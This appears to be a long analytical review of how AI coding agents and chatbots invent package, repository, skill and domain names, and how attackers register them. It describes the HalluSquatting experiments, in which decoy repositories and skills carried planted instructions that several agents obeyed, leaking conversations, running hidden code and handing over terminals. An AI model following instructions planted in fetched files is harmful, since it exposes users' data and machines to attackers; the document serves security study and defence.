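The figure for Claude Code is probably not a good guide to Anthropic's models. An agent program can run different models, and Hsu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from 2024, unless they state otherwise. With the same kind of skill but no agent program, that model named an invented package in 3.53% of its answers to tasks about long-popular packages. The agents' rates were lower, at 1.1% to 2.0%, as expected if agents catch some of their own mistakes, but the counts are too small to be sure.

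Most of these install commands would fail. In Churilov's data, people registered 1.1% of invented names within about six months. If the same share applied here, between one in 9,000 and one in 3,000 runs would install a package registered under an invented name. The rate would be higher if attackers favoured the most common names.

Text in a skill can greatly raise the rate of executed installs, to between 60% and 91% in these three agents. The text doesn't have to name a package or look malicious. The same is presumably true of text in rule files, which agents also read as standing instructions.

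The more optimistic claim that agents halve the number of invented packages often comes from Park's comparison. He gave 100 web-development tasks to 11 models without agent tools. He then ran the ten tasks with the most invented packages by hand in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The two command-line agents invented roughly half as many names as the plain models, and Cursor invented the fewest.

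The halving is weak evidence, because Park picked the tasks on which the plain models had done worst. Some of those bad results were probably bad luck, so the same models would probably have done better on a second run.

The tasks were also unusual because Park had another model write them and told it to require several libraries less than a year old. That model made some of the libraries up. One task lists five libraries with their release dates. Codex copied the list, and four of the five packages didn't exist. Park's five printed examples contain 11 nonexistent packages, eight of which repeat a library name from the task. His test therefore measures how agents handle false names in a request more than how often they invent names themselves.

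Cursor had three add-ons, which gave it current documentation, web search and a planning tool. Park plausibly credits the live lookups for Cursor's low rate, but Cursor also chose its own model for each task, so the model could explain some of the difference. None of the add-ons looked up names in PyPI itself. In one answer, Cursor listed two JavaScript tools as Python packages, a mistake that checking PyPI for the names would have caught.

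### Installs inside real companies

The best evidence that agents install unclaimed names outside the laboratory comes from the Israeli start-up that registered names it found in companies' llms.txt files. The first machine to report back belonged to a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more followed at other Fortune 500 companies and at start-ups. The test packages also recorded which programs had started each installation, and according to Schneier on Security, these records show that Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes agent were involved. None of the three makers had commented when the story came out.

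The records don't show whether a person approved the commands. Models may not have invented the names, and some may belong to renamed or abandoned packages, according to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*. But an agent that trusts the documentation will run the command wherever the name came from. The researchers didn't report how many agents read the files and installed nothing, so the test can't show what share of agents that read them installed something.

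### Repositories and the missing owner

A GitHub address has two parts, an owner and a project, as in `owner/project`. Different owners can use the same project name. A user who tells an agent to clone (copy) a project by its short name has left out the owner, so the agent must remember it, look it up or guess. This makes agents more likely to get the name wrong for a repository than for a package, whose name is usually complete on its own.

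Spira and colleagues published the main tests of this problem in July 2026. In the attack, which they call HalluSquatting, someone registers a repository or skill name that models invent and puts instructions for the agent inside. An agent that reads the files may follow the instructions, so the attacker doesn't need the victim to run a program directly.

They used 16 repositories. Ten were new projects from 2025 that had been on GitHub's trending list. Five were famous projects from 2013 to 2018, such as `awesome-python`, each with more than 180,000 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes). They kept the last, another popular recent project, to demonstrate the complete attack.

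They first tested six models without any tools: Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Each model wrote a clone command for each repository 100 times. On average, 92.4% of the addresses were wrong for the ten recent projects, compared with 0.9% for the five old ones.

The researchers think the models hadn't seen the recent projects in training. Models correctly located only projects older than their official training cutoffs, which supports this explanation. But the old projects are also among the most famous on GitHub, so the comparison can't show how models would do on an old project that few people have written about.

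The paper's summary says that invented addresses occur in "up to 85%" of cloning cases and "up to 100%" of skill installations, which doesn't seem to fit with an average of 92.4%. The figures count different things:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---:|---|
| 92.4% | Average rate of wrong addresses for recent repositories, across six models |
| 100% | The rate in 53 of the 60 combinations of a model and a recent repository |
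| 85.7% | GPT-5.2's average for recent repositories, which may be the source of the "85%" |
| 72.3% | Claude Opus 4.5's average for recent repositories, the lowest of the six |
| 27% | Share of answers about recent repositories that gave an address an outsider could register |

"Up to 85%" is therefore not a maximum for repositories. The "100%" in the summary means that all ten attempts to install a particular skill went wrong.

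The 27% is the most relevant figure for security because a wrong address is useful to an attacker only if nobody owns the account in it. Between 34% and 64% of the addresses pointed to existing accounts unrelated to the project. For four of the ten recent projects, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 most often gave Anthropic as the owner, and an outsider can't publish under Anthropic's account. Other answers had only a placeholder for the owner. The share that an outsider could register ranged from 2.8% to 58% across projects.

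Many of the registrable guesses follow one simple pattern, so an attacker could predict them without querying a model. Spira and colleagues report that in 26 of the 60 combinations, a single address made up more than half of the answers. An attacker could not register all of these addresses, because some were correct and others belonged to existing accounts, including Anthropic's. Spira and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that one registration would catch most of the requests.

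### How much a web search helps

Coding agents can search the web, and those that did so usually found the right repository. Google's Gemini CLI, running Gemini 2.5 Flash, rarely searched. Converting the percentages from its 500 attempts to clone the ten recent projects into counts gives this table:

| Outcome | After a search | Without a search |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct repository | 53 | 0 |
| Address an outsider could register | 0 | 130 |
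| Another wrong repository | 7 | 97 |
| No usable address | 14 | 199 |
| Total | 74 | 426 |

The agent never found the right repository without searching. Its searches led to the right one about 72% of the time and never to an address that an outsider could register.

Cursor's command-line tool did much better with most models. Two Gemini 3 models and two GPT-5 models searched in 59% to 99% of runs, and only 1.5% to 8% of their addresses were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 made no mistakes in the 155 runs where it gave an address. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no mistakes when it searched, but it searched in only 31% of runs. Every address it gave without searching was wrong, and its overall error rate was 71.5%.

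In another 1,500 runs with Cursor's tool, the researchers varied the wording of the request, using three models and five recent projects. Across all wordings, 6.6% of addresses were wrong after a search (62 of 939), compared with 99.1% without one (438 of 442). The agents decided when to search, so this wasn't a controlled experiment. But it's hard to see what else could explain so large a gap, since the models were unlikely to have learned about these projects in training. The error rate without a search would be much lower for famous old projects.

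Small changes in wording could greatly affect how often the agent searched. When the user told the agent to clone a project, Gemini 3 Flash searched 99% of the time and got 12% of addresses wrong. When the user asked it to print the clone command, it searched 2% of the time and got 98% wrong. The agent may treat the second request as a writing task that needs no research, but a user who runs the printed command faces the same danger.

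Sonnet tended the other way, with 79% wrong for the direct instruction and 50% for the printed command. These effects are consistent across the five projects for Gemini, but Sonnet's results vary a lot between projects, although Spira and colleagues describe the effects as consistent.

Searching also doesn't help much if several projects have the same name. For one such project, about half of the agents' addresses were wrong even when the user asked in a way that normally led the agents to search. A user can avoid the problem by giving the agent the full address.

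The agent program can matter as much as the model. With the same Gemini model, the January 2026 version of Cursor's tool searched in 5% to 15% of runs and chose an address that someone could register in 65% to 75%. When told directly to clone the project, the April version searched 95% of the time, and 5.6% of the addresses were wrong. When asked to print a command, it was still wrong 90% of the time. Any update could change these results again, so a user who keeps the same model can't assume the risk has stayed the same.

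### Skills

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines. It can install skills from ClawHub, a marketplace with more than 56,000 skills. Each skill has a display name and a unique identifier that the installer uses, and the two can be quite different. When a user asks for a skill by its display name, the assistant has to work out the identifier.

Spira and colleagues asked OpenClaw, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to install 14 skills ten times each. In 127 of the 140 attempts (91%), it chose an identifier that the skill's owner hadn't registered but an attacker could have, and in the other 13 it chose the correct one. Sometimes the model dropped a word from the skill's name. Other times it turned the display name into an identifier in the obvious way, but the owner had picked a different one. This second kind of mistake is hardly a hallucination, because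 a person who had seen only the display name would probably make the same guess.

The researchers chose skills whose names contain a word that the assistant tends to drop, or whose display names differ from their identifiers, so the 91% isn't an estimate for skills in general. They don't give a rate for a random sample of ClawHub skills.

The problem also affects popular skills. The researchers tested the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub with four models, ten times each. In 38 of the 40 attempts, the model chose the same registrable identifier, and in the other two it chose a wrong skill that already existed. Two other assistants that use ClawHub, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, made the same kinds of mistakes. Across three skills, the three assistants chose a registrable identifier in 85 of 90 attempts.

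ClawHub's installation guide caused many of the dropped words. The assistant reads this guide whenever a user asks for a skill, and the guide repeats one word so often that models seem to treat it as filler. Spira and colleagues tested this with six models outside OpenClaw. With the original guide, the models dropped the word in 48 of 60 answers to a request worded as an agent would receive it. After the researchers replaced the word throughout the guide, the number fell to 17. Ten of those came from Claude Opus 4.6, which dropped the word every time with either version. ClawHub could therefore prevent much of this error by editing one file.

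Without the guide, the models didn't drop the word, but most made up other installation commands, some of which pointed to packages or GitHub addresses that didn't exist. Removing the instructions altogether would therefore replace one error with others.

A search is also less reliable here than it was for repositories. ClawHub's search compares the user's words with text each skill's publisher wrote, so an attacker can influence the results. For three skills with Chinese documentation, an English request ranked the researchers' decoy first, with more than twice the score of the next result. The real skill wasn't in the top ten, so searching before installing would have seemed to confirm the wrong name to an agent.

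### From the wrong repository to running commands

To test the complete attack on repositories, Spira and colleagues registered the account name that models most often guessed for the sixteenth project. They tested Cursor, Cursor's command-line tool, Gemini CLI, Windsurf, GitHub's Copilot Chat and Cline 20 times each. They counted how often each assistant fetched the decoy and how often it then followed the planted instructions, which included running a script that collected fake passwords.

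Windsurf fetched the decoy in all 20 trials and carried out the instructions in 13. Cursor fetched it in seven. The researchers give success rates of 20% to 65% for the six assistants. These rates seem to be for the complete attack and not just the fetching, since Windsurf's 13 out of 20 is 65%.

Some assistants, notably Gemini CLI and Cline, sometimes read the decoy repository's introductory file right after copying the repository and acted on it without further input from the user. Cursor, Windsurf and Copilot Chat needed a harmless follow-up, such as a question about how to run the project. No assistant refused because of what the files said, even when the planted text was crude and openly addressed to AI agents. The assistants seem to have trusted the repository because they treated it as the project the user had asked for.

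The project was a fairly easy target. The guessed address that the researchers registered made up 57% of answers on average across the six models without tools. For the ten other recent projects, the most common address averaged between 14% and 35% of answers, and an outsider couldn't always register it. An attacker would probably catch a smaller share of requests for most of those projects.

OpenClaw fetched the decoy skill in 8 to 10 out of 10 trials, depending on the model. Once a hostile test skill was on the machine, the assistants sent the user's conversation to the researchers' server every time and handed over control of the terminal in 88% of trials. GPT-5.4 was the only model that fully inspected the skill's scripts before running them, but the attack still succeeded in 4 out of 10 trials. All the Claude models ran the hidden code every time.

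The researchers multiply the fetching and execution rates to estimate overall success rates of 96% for stealing conversations and 84% for taking over the terminal. They never ran the attack from start to finish, because they published only harmless copies on ClawHub and added the hostile code to a skill on their own machine.

This was the responsible approach, but it means the hostile skill never faced ClawHub's security scanners. Spira and colleagues argue that such scanners are easy to get past, citing a count of 824 malicious skills found on ClawHub. Some malicious skills do get through, then, but we can't tell from the count how many ClawHub blocks.

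The researchers present HalluSquatting mainly as a way to build a botnet, a network of hijacked machines under one attacker's control, and SecurityWeek also emphasized this use. The researchers didn't build a botnet or measure how many machines one could reach. A botnet's size would depend on how often people ask for new projects and skills by short name alone, and on how quickly someone noticed the decoy. The tests used products from the first half of 2026, and later versions may search more often or ask for approval at different points.

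### How the companies responded

Spira and colleagues reported the problem to the companies before publishing, and most that replied treated it as outside the scope of their security programmes. GitHub said in February 2026 that letting people create repositories under available names is expected behaviour, and that the risk comes from models and agents. Anthropic closed the report in May because its programme excludes hallucinations and the agents were other companies' products. It referred the researchers to a separate address for problems with model behaviour, but they had received no reply from there when they wrote their paper. OpenAI and xAI also said model behaviour was out of scope.

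These decisions determine who gets a reward and don't necessarily mean the companies consider the attack harmless. But each company can attribute the problem to another part of the chain. GitHub provides the name, the model guesses it, and the agent program runs the command.

Cursor and OpenClaw gave weaker reasons. Cursor compared the attack to a user asking the agent to clone an untrusted repository, and OpenClaw said the attack depends on a trusted user installing an attacker's skill. But in these tests, the user asked for a real project or skill, and the assistant replaced it with another one.

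NanoClaw's developers argued that their design already limits the damage, because each agent runs in an isolated environment called a container, and the attack didn't escape it. The container protects the rest of the computer, but not the conversations and passwords the user has given the agent.

In their replies, Google, Cline and ClawHub left open the possibility of changes. Google filed a bug with the team responsible for the product but didn't promise a fix. Cline said it would consider warnings or other guardrails. ClawHub agreed that guessed identifiers are a supply-chain risk, but maintained that an attacker would still have to get past its scanners. It was considering whether to reserve the riskiest names and make assistants confirm a skill's identity before installing it.

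## Does the same thing happen with web addresses?

Models also invent web addresses, some of them on domains that nobody owns. *Phantom Squatting*, a June 2026 report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, takes its title from its term for registering such domains. It describes five domains that somebody registered 23 to 51 days after two models produced them. It doesn't show that the people who registered the domains, or anyone who visited them, got the addresses from a model.

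### How a domain differs from a package name

In the address `login.example.com/account`, the domain is `example.com`. Its owner also controls the subdomain (`login`) and the path (`/account`). An outsider can register an invented domain if nobody owns it, but usually can't create an invented subdomain or path on someone else's domain. Services like Google Sites are an exception because they let anyone publish a page on the provider's domain.

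Registering a package name is free, as Churilov notes, but a domain costs money. A study of mistyped links put the price at under $20, according to the abstract reprinted in *Exploiting Mistyped URLs* (Schneier, 2024). At that price, 1,000 domains could cost an attacker up to $20,000, so registering long lists of guesses makes less sense than it does on PyPI or npm.

It's also harder to tell whether a domain is the right one. Anyone can look up whether a domain exists, but no public registry lists all the domains a company owns, as Mashood and Nabeel point out in *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?* (2026). A company's real domains can also look suspicious, such as google-web.com, which Google owns.

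A domain's owner can copy a bank's login page and collect passwords from people who don't write code. If a developer builds the address into a program, the program may send data there every time it runs. *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* (2025), by the security company Netcraft, describes a fake programming interface for the Solana cryptocurrency network that sent payments to the attacker's wallet. Netcraft found at least five victims who had copied the code into public projects. The attacker had promoted a real domain, so the attack didn't depend on a model inventing one.

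A coding agent could also fetch an invented address while looking for documentation. Whoever owned the domain could then give the agent false instructions, including a command to install malware. Unit 42 considers autonomous agents the most serious target for phantom squatting, but it didn't test any.

### The test of 913 brands

Unit 42 used an automated system to research 913 brands and write 685,339 prompts about their services. It gave these to two small models released in April and June 2025, which it doesn't name. They produced about 2.1 million different addresses:

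| Result | Addresses | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Did not resolve | 809,455 | 37.28% |
| High risk, such as parked domains and adult content | 41,313 | 1.90% |
| Already flagged as malicious | 13,229 | 0.61% |

The 37.28% is a share of distinct addresses, not the chance that a user will receive a bad one. Unit 42 counted each address once, so a correct login page that the models gave 1,000 times counts as much as an invented address that appeared once. It also left out answers in which the model gave no address or said it didn't know.

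The prompts were also unusual because Unit 42 designed them to exploit known weaknesses, such as models' tendency to accept a false premise. Some were requests for things like an administrator's dashboard, which a company may not have or may not make public. The results are therefore closer to those for prompts that contain a false package name than to those for ordinary coding questions.

The 13,229 malicious addresses are a separate problem. About two-thirds were linked to malware and 16% to phishing. Unit 42 describes them as hallucinated, but they were already on record as threats, so the models may have learned some of them from their training data. Others may be pages on real sites that criminals had hacked.

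### Which invented addresses can an outsider register?

Unit 42 divides the addresses that didn't resolve by the part the model invented. The counts follow from its percentages:

| Invented part | Share | Addresses, approximately |
|---|---:|---:|
| Path on a real domain | 49.7% | 402,000 |
| Subdomain of a real domain | 39.5% | 320,000 |
| Whole domain | 10.8% | 87,600 |

By these definitions, an outsider could register only the domains in the last row. But Unit 42 also says the 809,455 addresses reduce to about 250,000 unregistered domains, which is impossible if only 87,600 addresses had an unregistered domain.

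Unit 42 may have counted some addresses as invented subdomains even though their domains were also invented. In the case descriptions, several of the addresses that led Unit 42 to a domain had both parts invented, such as an `admin` address on a domain that nobody owned. If Unit 42 counted them this way, the 250,000 could be right and the description of the middle row wrong. The share of all addresses with a registrable domain would then be somewhere between 4% and 19%.

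The overall failure rate is also a poor guide to which model is riskier. The April model's addresses failed 44.6% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the June model. But the whole domain failed for about 5.5% of the June model's addresses (20% of its failures) and about 3% of the April model's.

The models' temperature, which controls how random their output is, made little difference at ordinary settings. The share of addresses that didn't resolve was 34.64% at a temperature of 0.1 and 32.52% at 0.7, but rose to 43.10% at 1.5. The malicious share stayed at about 0.6% throughout.

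### Login pages and assistants that search the web

Netcraft's 2025 test used more ordinary questions. It asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family of models where to log in to 50 brands, in the words of a customer who had lost a bookmark. The answers contained 97 different domains:

| Who controlled the domain | Domains | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| The brand | 64 | 66% |
| Nobody, or an owner with no active site | 28 | 29% |
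| An unrelated business | 5 | 5% |

Netcraft's 34% is a share of distinct domains, so it doesn't support the company's conclusion that over a third of people who ask a chatbot for a login page could end up on a site that doesn't belong to the brand. If the models usually gave the correct address and only occasionally a wrong one, far fewer than a third of users would see a wrong one. The 28 domains include parked ones, which already have owners.

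Assistants that search the web have less need to guess addresses, but their searches can turn up a criminal's site. In June 2026, Netcraft asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the login pages of large banks and retailers. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports that about 49 of the 2,905 answers (1.7%) contained malicious links, and that 0.28% of all 20,706 links were malicious.

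These were live sites that attackers controlled, not invented addresses. Netcraft expects criminals to focus more on getting their pages into AI search results than on registering names that models might invent. That seems plausible, since a page that search tools can find doesn't depend on a model inventing its address. But the 2026 report doesn't give the number of links to unregistered domains, so the two tests can't show whether models now invent addresses less often.

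Web search doesn't seem to eliminate invented addresses. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the sources cited by ten models and agents, most of which had web search. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses didn't work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, so they had probably never existed, though some may have been real pages that the archive missed. The figures are for complete addresses, and many of the failures may be invented paths on real sites.

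Rao and colleagues then gave three models a tool for checking links. The share of broken links in their answers fell below 1%, with GPT-5.1's falling from 16.0% to 0.6%. The tool is useful for citations, but it wouldn't protect anyone from phantom squatting, because the link works once an attacker has registered the domain and put up a page.

Giving a model a search tool doesn't guarantee that it will stop guessing. Mashood and Nabeel asked models to list 50 domains owned by each of 36 brands that phishers often imitate. From memory, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 74% right on average. With a search tool that timed out for most brands, it got 4.7% right, because it filled its lists with plausible domains that didn't exist. The requirement to list exactly 50 probably encouraged this.

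### Domains that somebody registered later

Unit 42 put the unregistered domains on a watch list and monitored new registrations. It describes these six cases:

| Organisation imitated | Registered after the models produced the name | Use |
|---|---:|---|
| Postal service's online marketplace | 23 days | Phishing for payment and identity details |
| Regional European bank | 35 days | Not described |
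| Sports betting company | 40 days | Phishing |
| Another sports betting company | 45 days | Phishing |
| National postal service | 51 days | Malicious Android app |
| Bank in the United Arab Emirates | 11 months *before* | Phishing for IT staff's passwords |

The report's summary gives a range of 18 to 51 days, but none of the cases has an 18-day gap. The technical details list a seventh domain without a date, and it may be the missing case. The two betting domains aren't independent evidence, because the same person or group registered them within 18 minutes of each other.

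Unit 42 gives most attention to the postal marketplace. On 8 March 2026, its two models produced 13 addresses on the same unregistered domain, which appeared at all three temperatures. On 31 March, somebody registered the domain and used a phishing kit called Montana Empire to put up a copy of the marketplace. The kit collected card details and identity numbers, and its operator could approve victims' one-time passwords by hand.

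The attacker had built the kit with an AI coding assistant. From this, Unit 42 argues that the attacker and Unit 42's own system arrived at the domain through the same mechanism. The session logs it describes show the assistant copying shop pages and writing the site's code, but Unit 42 doesn't report anything in them about choosing a domain.

### Did models cause these registrations?

Phishers were registering domains that combine brand names with other words, a practice known as combosquatting, well before ChatGPT. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Kintis, Miramirkhani and colleagues, 2017) found 2.7 million such domains for 268 popular trademarks in nearly six years of internet records, though most were not known to be malicious. Of the 2.7 million, 40% added just one word or fragment to the trademark. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found a brand name in about a third of the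 phishing domains it examined.

The names in Unit 42's cases fit this old habit. The parts of the names that Unit 42 left visible include `login`, `business`, `post-app` and `empresas`, the Spanish and Portuguese word for "companies". A phisher could easily think of these without a model. Unit 42's list also had about 274 domains per brand, so some were likely to match a phisher's choice by coincidence.

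The Emirati bank case is better evidence of coincidence than of copying. A criminal registered the domain on 1 April 2025, and Unit 42's models produced the same name 11 months later. Unit 42 writes that models and human attackers "independently converged" in such cases, which contradicts its claim that attackers are exploiting names the models invent.

It also says both models came out before criminals registered the domains, so the models couldn't have learned the names in training. But the second model came out in June 2025, after the Emirati bank domain was registered. For the European bank, Unit 42 detected a re-registration, so somebody had owned the domain before, and the models may have learned the name from text about its earlier use.

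The OECD's *AI-Hallucinated Domains Enable New Cyberattacks via Phantom Squatting* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, omits these doubts. It reports as fact that attackers are registering hallucinated domains and have stolen passwords as a result.

Unit 42 doesn't report how many of its 250,000 domains anyone registered, for good or bad purposes, and it didn't track a comparison group. Its parent company sells products that block malicious domains, which gives it a commercial reason to present the matches as a new threat.

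A fair test would compare the domains the models invented with equally plausible ones they hadn't produced, matched by brand, length and type of word. Researchers would track what share of each list criminals registered. If the shares were the same, the models' list would predict registrations no better than ordinary guesswork. A higher share for the models' list would show that models can predict what phishers choose, but the phishers might still have thought of the names themselves. A rise in registrations of particular names soon after the release of the first model to invent them would be stronger evidence of copying.

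Hardly anyone types a brand name plus an extra word by accident, as Kintis and colleagues point out, so phishers have to lure people to these domains with emails or other messages. They wouldn't need to if a model recommended the domain, but Unit 42 doesn't identify any visitors who came from a model.

Researchers could measure this by registering some invented domains, along with matched domains that no model had produced, and comparing the visits. The comparison matters because any new domain attracts some automated visits, just as any new package attracts automatic downloads. A 2024 study used much the same method to study links that website developers had mistyped. The researchers registered 51 domains that nobody had ever owned, and 88% of them received more traffic than similar new domains without such links, as one of the researchers explains in The Conversation.

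### Watch lists and other defences

A watch list could be useful even if all the matches are coincidences, because a defender only needs to know which domains criminals are likely to register. Unit 42 noticed both postal domains within a day of registration. But it doesn't say how many false alarms the list produced or how many phishing domains it missed.

Simpler methods might work as well as Unit 42's list. A company can already search newly registered domains for its own name, which would probably have caught most of these cases. *PhishReplicant* (2023) describes a system that finds domains with names similar to those of known phishing domains, including some that don't contain the exact brand name. Unit 42 didn't compare its list with either method.

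Defenders also have to check who registered a domain, since it may be the brand itself. Mashood and Nabeel found that models working from memory recognised at most 26% of the domains that brands owned. With access to a search tool and WHOIS, the registration records for domains, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised 80% and wrongly attributed only one of 1,795 other domains to the brand. The test favours WHOIS somewhat, because the researchers had used the same kind of record to decide which domains belonged to each brand.

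A company could instead buy the invented domains before anyone else does. Netcraft calls this impractical because models will always invent more. But Unit 42's list averages 274 domains per brand, and registering that many at under $20 each would cost less than $5,500. A large bank could easily afford that, and could start with the names models repeat most often.

Companies can't rely on domain registrars to stop attackers. *INFERMAL* (2025) found only two registrars that blocked names containing a trademark. Another automatically suggested that a made-up Facebook login domain would suit a secure, official login page. Formal trademark dispute procedures begin only after somebody has registered the domain, and by then a phishing site may already be running.

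## Can a model be made to invent fewer names?

Several methods make small models invent far fewer package names. Retraining can reduce the share of invented names from around 20% to 2% or 3%, and restricting what a model may write after `pip install` guarantees that the name comes from a chosen list. Gentler methods, such as adding information about real packages to the prompt, help less and sometimes make the problem worse. The studies below tested these methods only on freely downloadable models, most of them with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Most of the methods accept any name in the registry, including one an attacker has registered.

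### Retrieval and self-checking

Retrieval gives the model some real packages to choose from. For their 2024 study, Spracklen and colleagues took the 20,000 most popular packages on PyPI and had Llama-2 write five questions for each package that it could help answer. This produced 65,000 statements linking a package to a topic. When a request for code came in, their system found the five statements closest to it in meaning and added them to the prompt.

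Self-checking, also called self-refinement, uses no outside information. The researchers asked the model whether the packages it had just named were valid. If the answer was no, they told it to try again without those packages, up to five times.

They tested both methods, along with fine-tuning, on two small models from 2023. The table gives the invented share of packages in percent.

| Method | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
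|---|---:|---:|
| None | 16.14 | 26.28 |
| Retrieval | 12.24 | 13.40 |
| Self-checking | 13.04 | 25.51 |
| Fine-tuning | 2.66 | 10.27 |
| All three | 2.40 | 9.32 |

Self-checking did almost nothing for CodeLlama, which calls most names valid and so rarely found anything to correct.

Later tests of retrieval gave mixed results. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Retrieval reduced DeepSeek Coder's invented share from 8.39% to 5.77% but changed the other four models' shares by less than a percentage point. Self-checking lowered the invented share for all five models, by 10% to 40% of its original value. Answers took 10% to 70% longer with retrieval and 5% to 94% longer with self-checking.

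Djire and colleagues found that the effect of retrieval depends heavily on the programming language. These are the averages for their eight small models, calculated from their detailed results, in percent:

| Language | No defence | Retrieval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Python | 22.2 | 11.5 |
| JavaScript | 23.4 | 36.1 |
| Ruby | 35.1 | 11.7 |
| Rust | 38.2 | 13.3 |

For JavaScript, retrieval made seven of the eight models invent names more often. Djire and colleagues suspect a problem with their index of npm packages or its settings, but they didn't identify one. They report in their summary that retrieval lowered the rate in 18 of the 32 combinations of model and language, but their detailed results show a reduction in 24. In 19 of those 24, retrieval did better than every other defence they tried.

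Zheng and colleagues found that both methods helped much less with Rust. They retrieved five relevant packages from the 10,000 most downloaded and added them to the prompt with a list of standard modules. The rates at which three open models invented crates changed by between −1.9 and +0.3 percentage points. Self-checking lowered the rates by 2.2 to 3.3 points. But many of the "invented crates" in that study are probably standard modules in correct code, which neither method could be expected to fix.

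### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on selected examples. Spracklen and colleagues took answers from their main experiment, removed the invented packages, and retrained the two models on the remaining 560,000 examples, each of which paired a task or a piece of code with a list of real packages. DeepSeek's rate of invented packages fell to 2.66%, lower than that of any GPT model in the study. Adding retrieval and self-checking lowered it only to 2.40%, so fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the reduction.

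The training also made DeepSeek much worse at programming. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with automatic tests, the share of problems it solved at the first attempt fell from 51.4% to 25.3%. CodeLlama's fell from 19.6% to 16.4%. The training examples probably explain some of the decline, because they covered listing packages but not writing programs.

Liu and colleagues later tested the same fine-tuned models and found a similar loss for DeepSeek, from 72.6% to 45.7%. But they measured a far larger one for CodeLlama, from 18.3% to 4.3%. In their tests, both models also often failed to follow instructions about the format of their answers. Spracklen and colleagues had pointed out that the fine-tuned models still scored about as well as some other well-known models of the time, but that doesn't help a developer who chose DeepSeek because it was better than those models.

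### Why a low rate isn't enough

A model can avoid inventing packages by naming fewer, or none. When Liu and colleagues combined retrieval with self-checking, invented packages fell from 6.27% to 1.30% of those CodeLlama named. But the model named 231 packages instead of 1,004, so the number of real ones fell from 941 to 228.

Djire and colleagues introduced a utility score to detect this. They had written each task from the description of a real package. For each task, they made a reference set of that package and the others with the most similar descriptions. A name is useful if it belongs to this set. The score combines two measures:

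Precision = useful names ÷ all names the model gave

Recall = useful names ÷ names in the reference set

Utility = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference set has five packages and the model names three. One is in the set, one is real but unrelated, and one is invented. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/5, utility is 0.25, and the invented share is 1/3.

An answer that names nothing counts as 0% in the average rate per prompt, because it contains no invented names. Djire and colleagues also give every empty answer a utility of 0. A model that always gave empty answers would have a perfect rate and the worst possible utility.

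The utility score is better for comparing defences than for judging whether a model's recommendations are good. With a reference set of ten packages, a model that names only the best one has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.1, so it scores only 0.18, even though most programming tasks don't need ten similar packages. The average score across models and defences fell from 0.155 to 0.043 when the researchers enlarged the reference set from one package to ten.

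### Changing how the model chooses words

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and a decoding rule picks one. The usual rule is partly random. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, which takes no extra computation.

Djire and colleagues tested greedy decoding, four more elaborate decoding rules, retrieval and self-checking. The percentages below, calculated from their detailed results, are the shares of names that were invented, averaged across the four languages. The last column leaves out the two DeepSeek models.

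| Defence | How it works | Eight models | Six models |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | Picks tokens partly by chance | 29.7 | 29.3 |
| Retrieval | Adds real packages to the prompt | 18.1 | 17.3 |
| Self-checking | Has the model revise its answer | 25.6 | 23.4 |
| Greedy decoding | Picks the most likely token | 25.6 | 21.7 |
| Nudging | Lets a second model choose when the first is unsure | 26.5 | 17.1 |
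| Contrastive decoding | Favours tokens that a stronger model prefers more than a weaker one does | 29.8 | 23.7 |
| Active layer-contrastive decoding | Compares the model's late and early layers when it is unsure | 33.8 | 25.2 |
| DoLa | Compares late and early layers throughout | 38.0 | 23.1 |

The ranking depends a lot on the DeepSeek models. For example, DoLa raised the share of invented names from the smaller DeepSeek model above 83% in every language. For the other six models, all the decoding rules did better than no defence, and nudging did as well as retrieval. Djire and colleagues used the same settings for every model, so DoLa might have worked on DeepSeek with different settings.

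The comparison is unfair, though, because nudging used the largest model in the same family as its second model. Some of the improvement in the smallest models may come from a bigger model writing part of the answer. Nudging can also damage code. When DeepSeek-6.7b wrote Rust programs with it, 29% had syntax errors.

Djire and colleagues conclude that greedy decoding, on average, best balances a low rate of invented names with useful recommendations. It had the highest utility with every reference set they tried. But that comparison doesn't include retrieval, which lowered the average rate far more.

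The size of greedy decoding's effect is also uncertain. For Llama-8b and DeepSeek-6.7b, the reported rates with and without it are identical to one decimal place in all four languages. Sampling involves chance and greedy decoding doesn't, so such a match would be a remarkable coincidence, and there may be a mistake in the runs or the table. DeepSeek-1.3b did worse with greedy decoding in every language. Zheng and colleagues also found no significant effect of temperature on their Rust results. Greedy decoding is easy to try, but it probably won't help much.

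Most of these results come from asking models for lists of packages. When Djire and colleagues asked for complete programs, self-checking increased the number of both real and invented packages. A defence that reduces invented names in lists may therefore do little to reduce them in code.

### When the prompt contains a false name

These defences are much weaker when the user asks for a package that doesn't exist. With no defence, such prompts raised the eight models' average share of invented names by about 44 points, from 29.7% to 73.2%. Djire and colleagues summarise the increase as "up to 45" points, but it was larger for some models. Gemma-4b's rate for JavaScript rose by 74 points, from 14.6% to 88.6%.

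Changing the decoding rule rarely helps when the prompt contains the name, because the model is likely to repeat it. None of the decoding rules checks whether the package exists.

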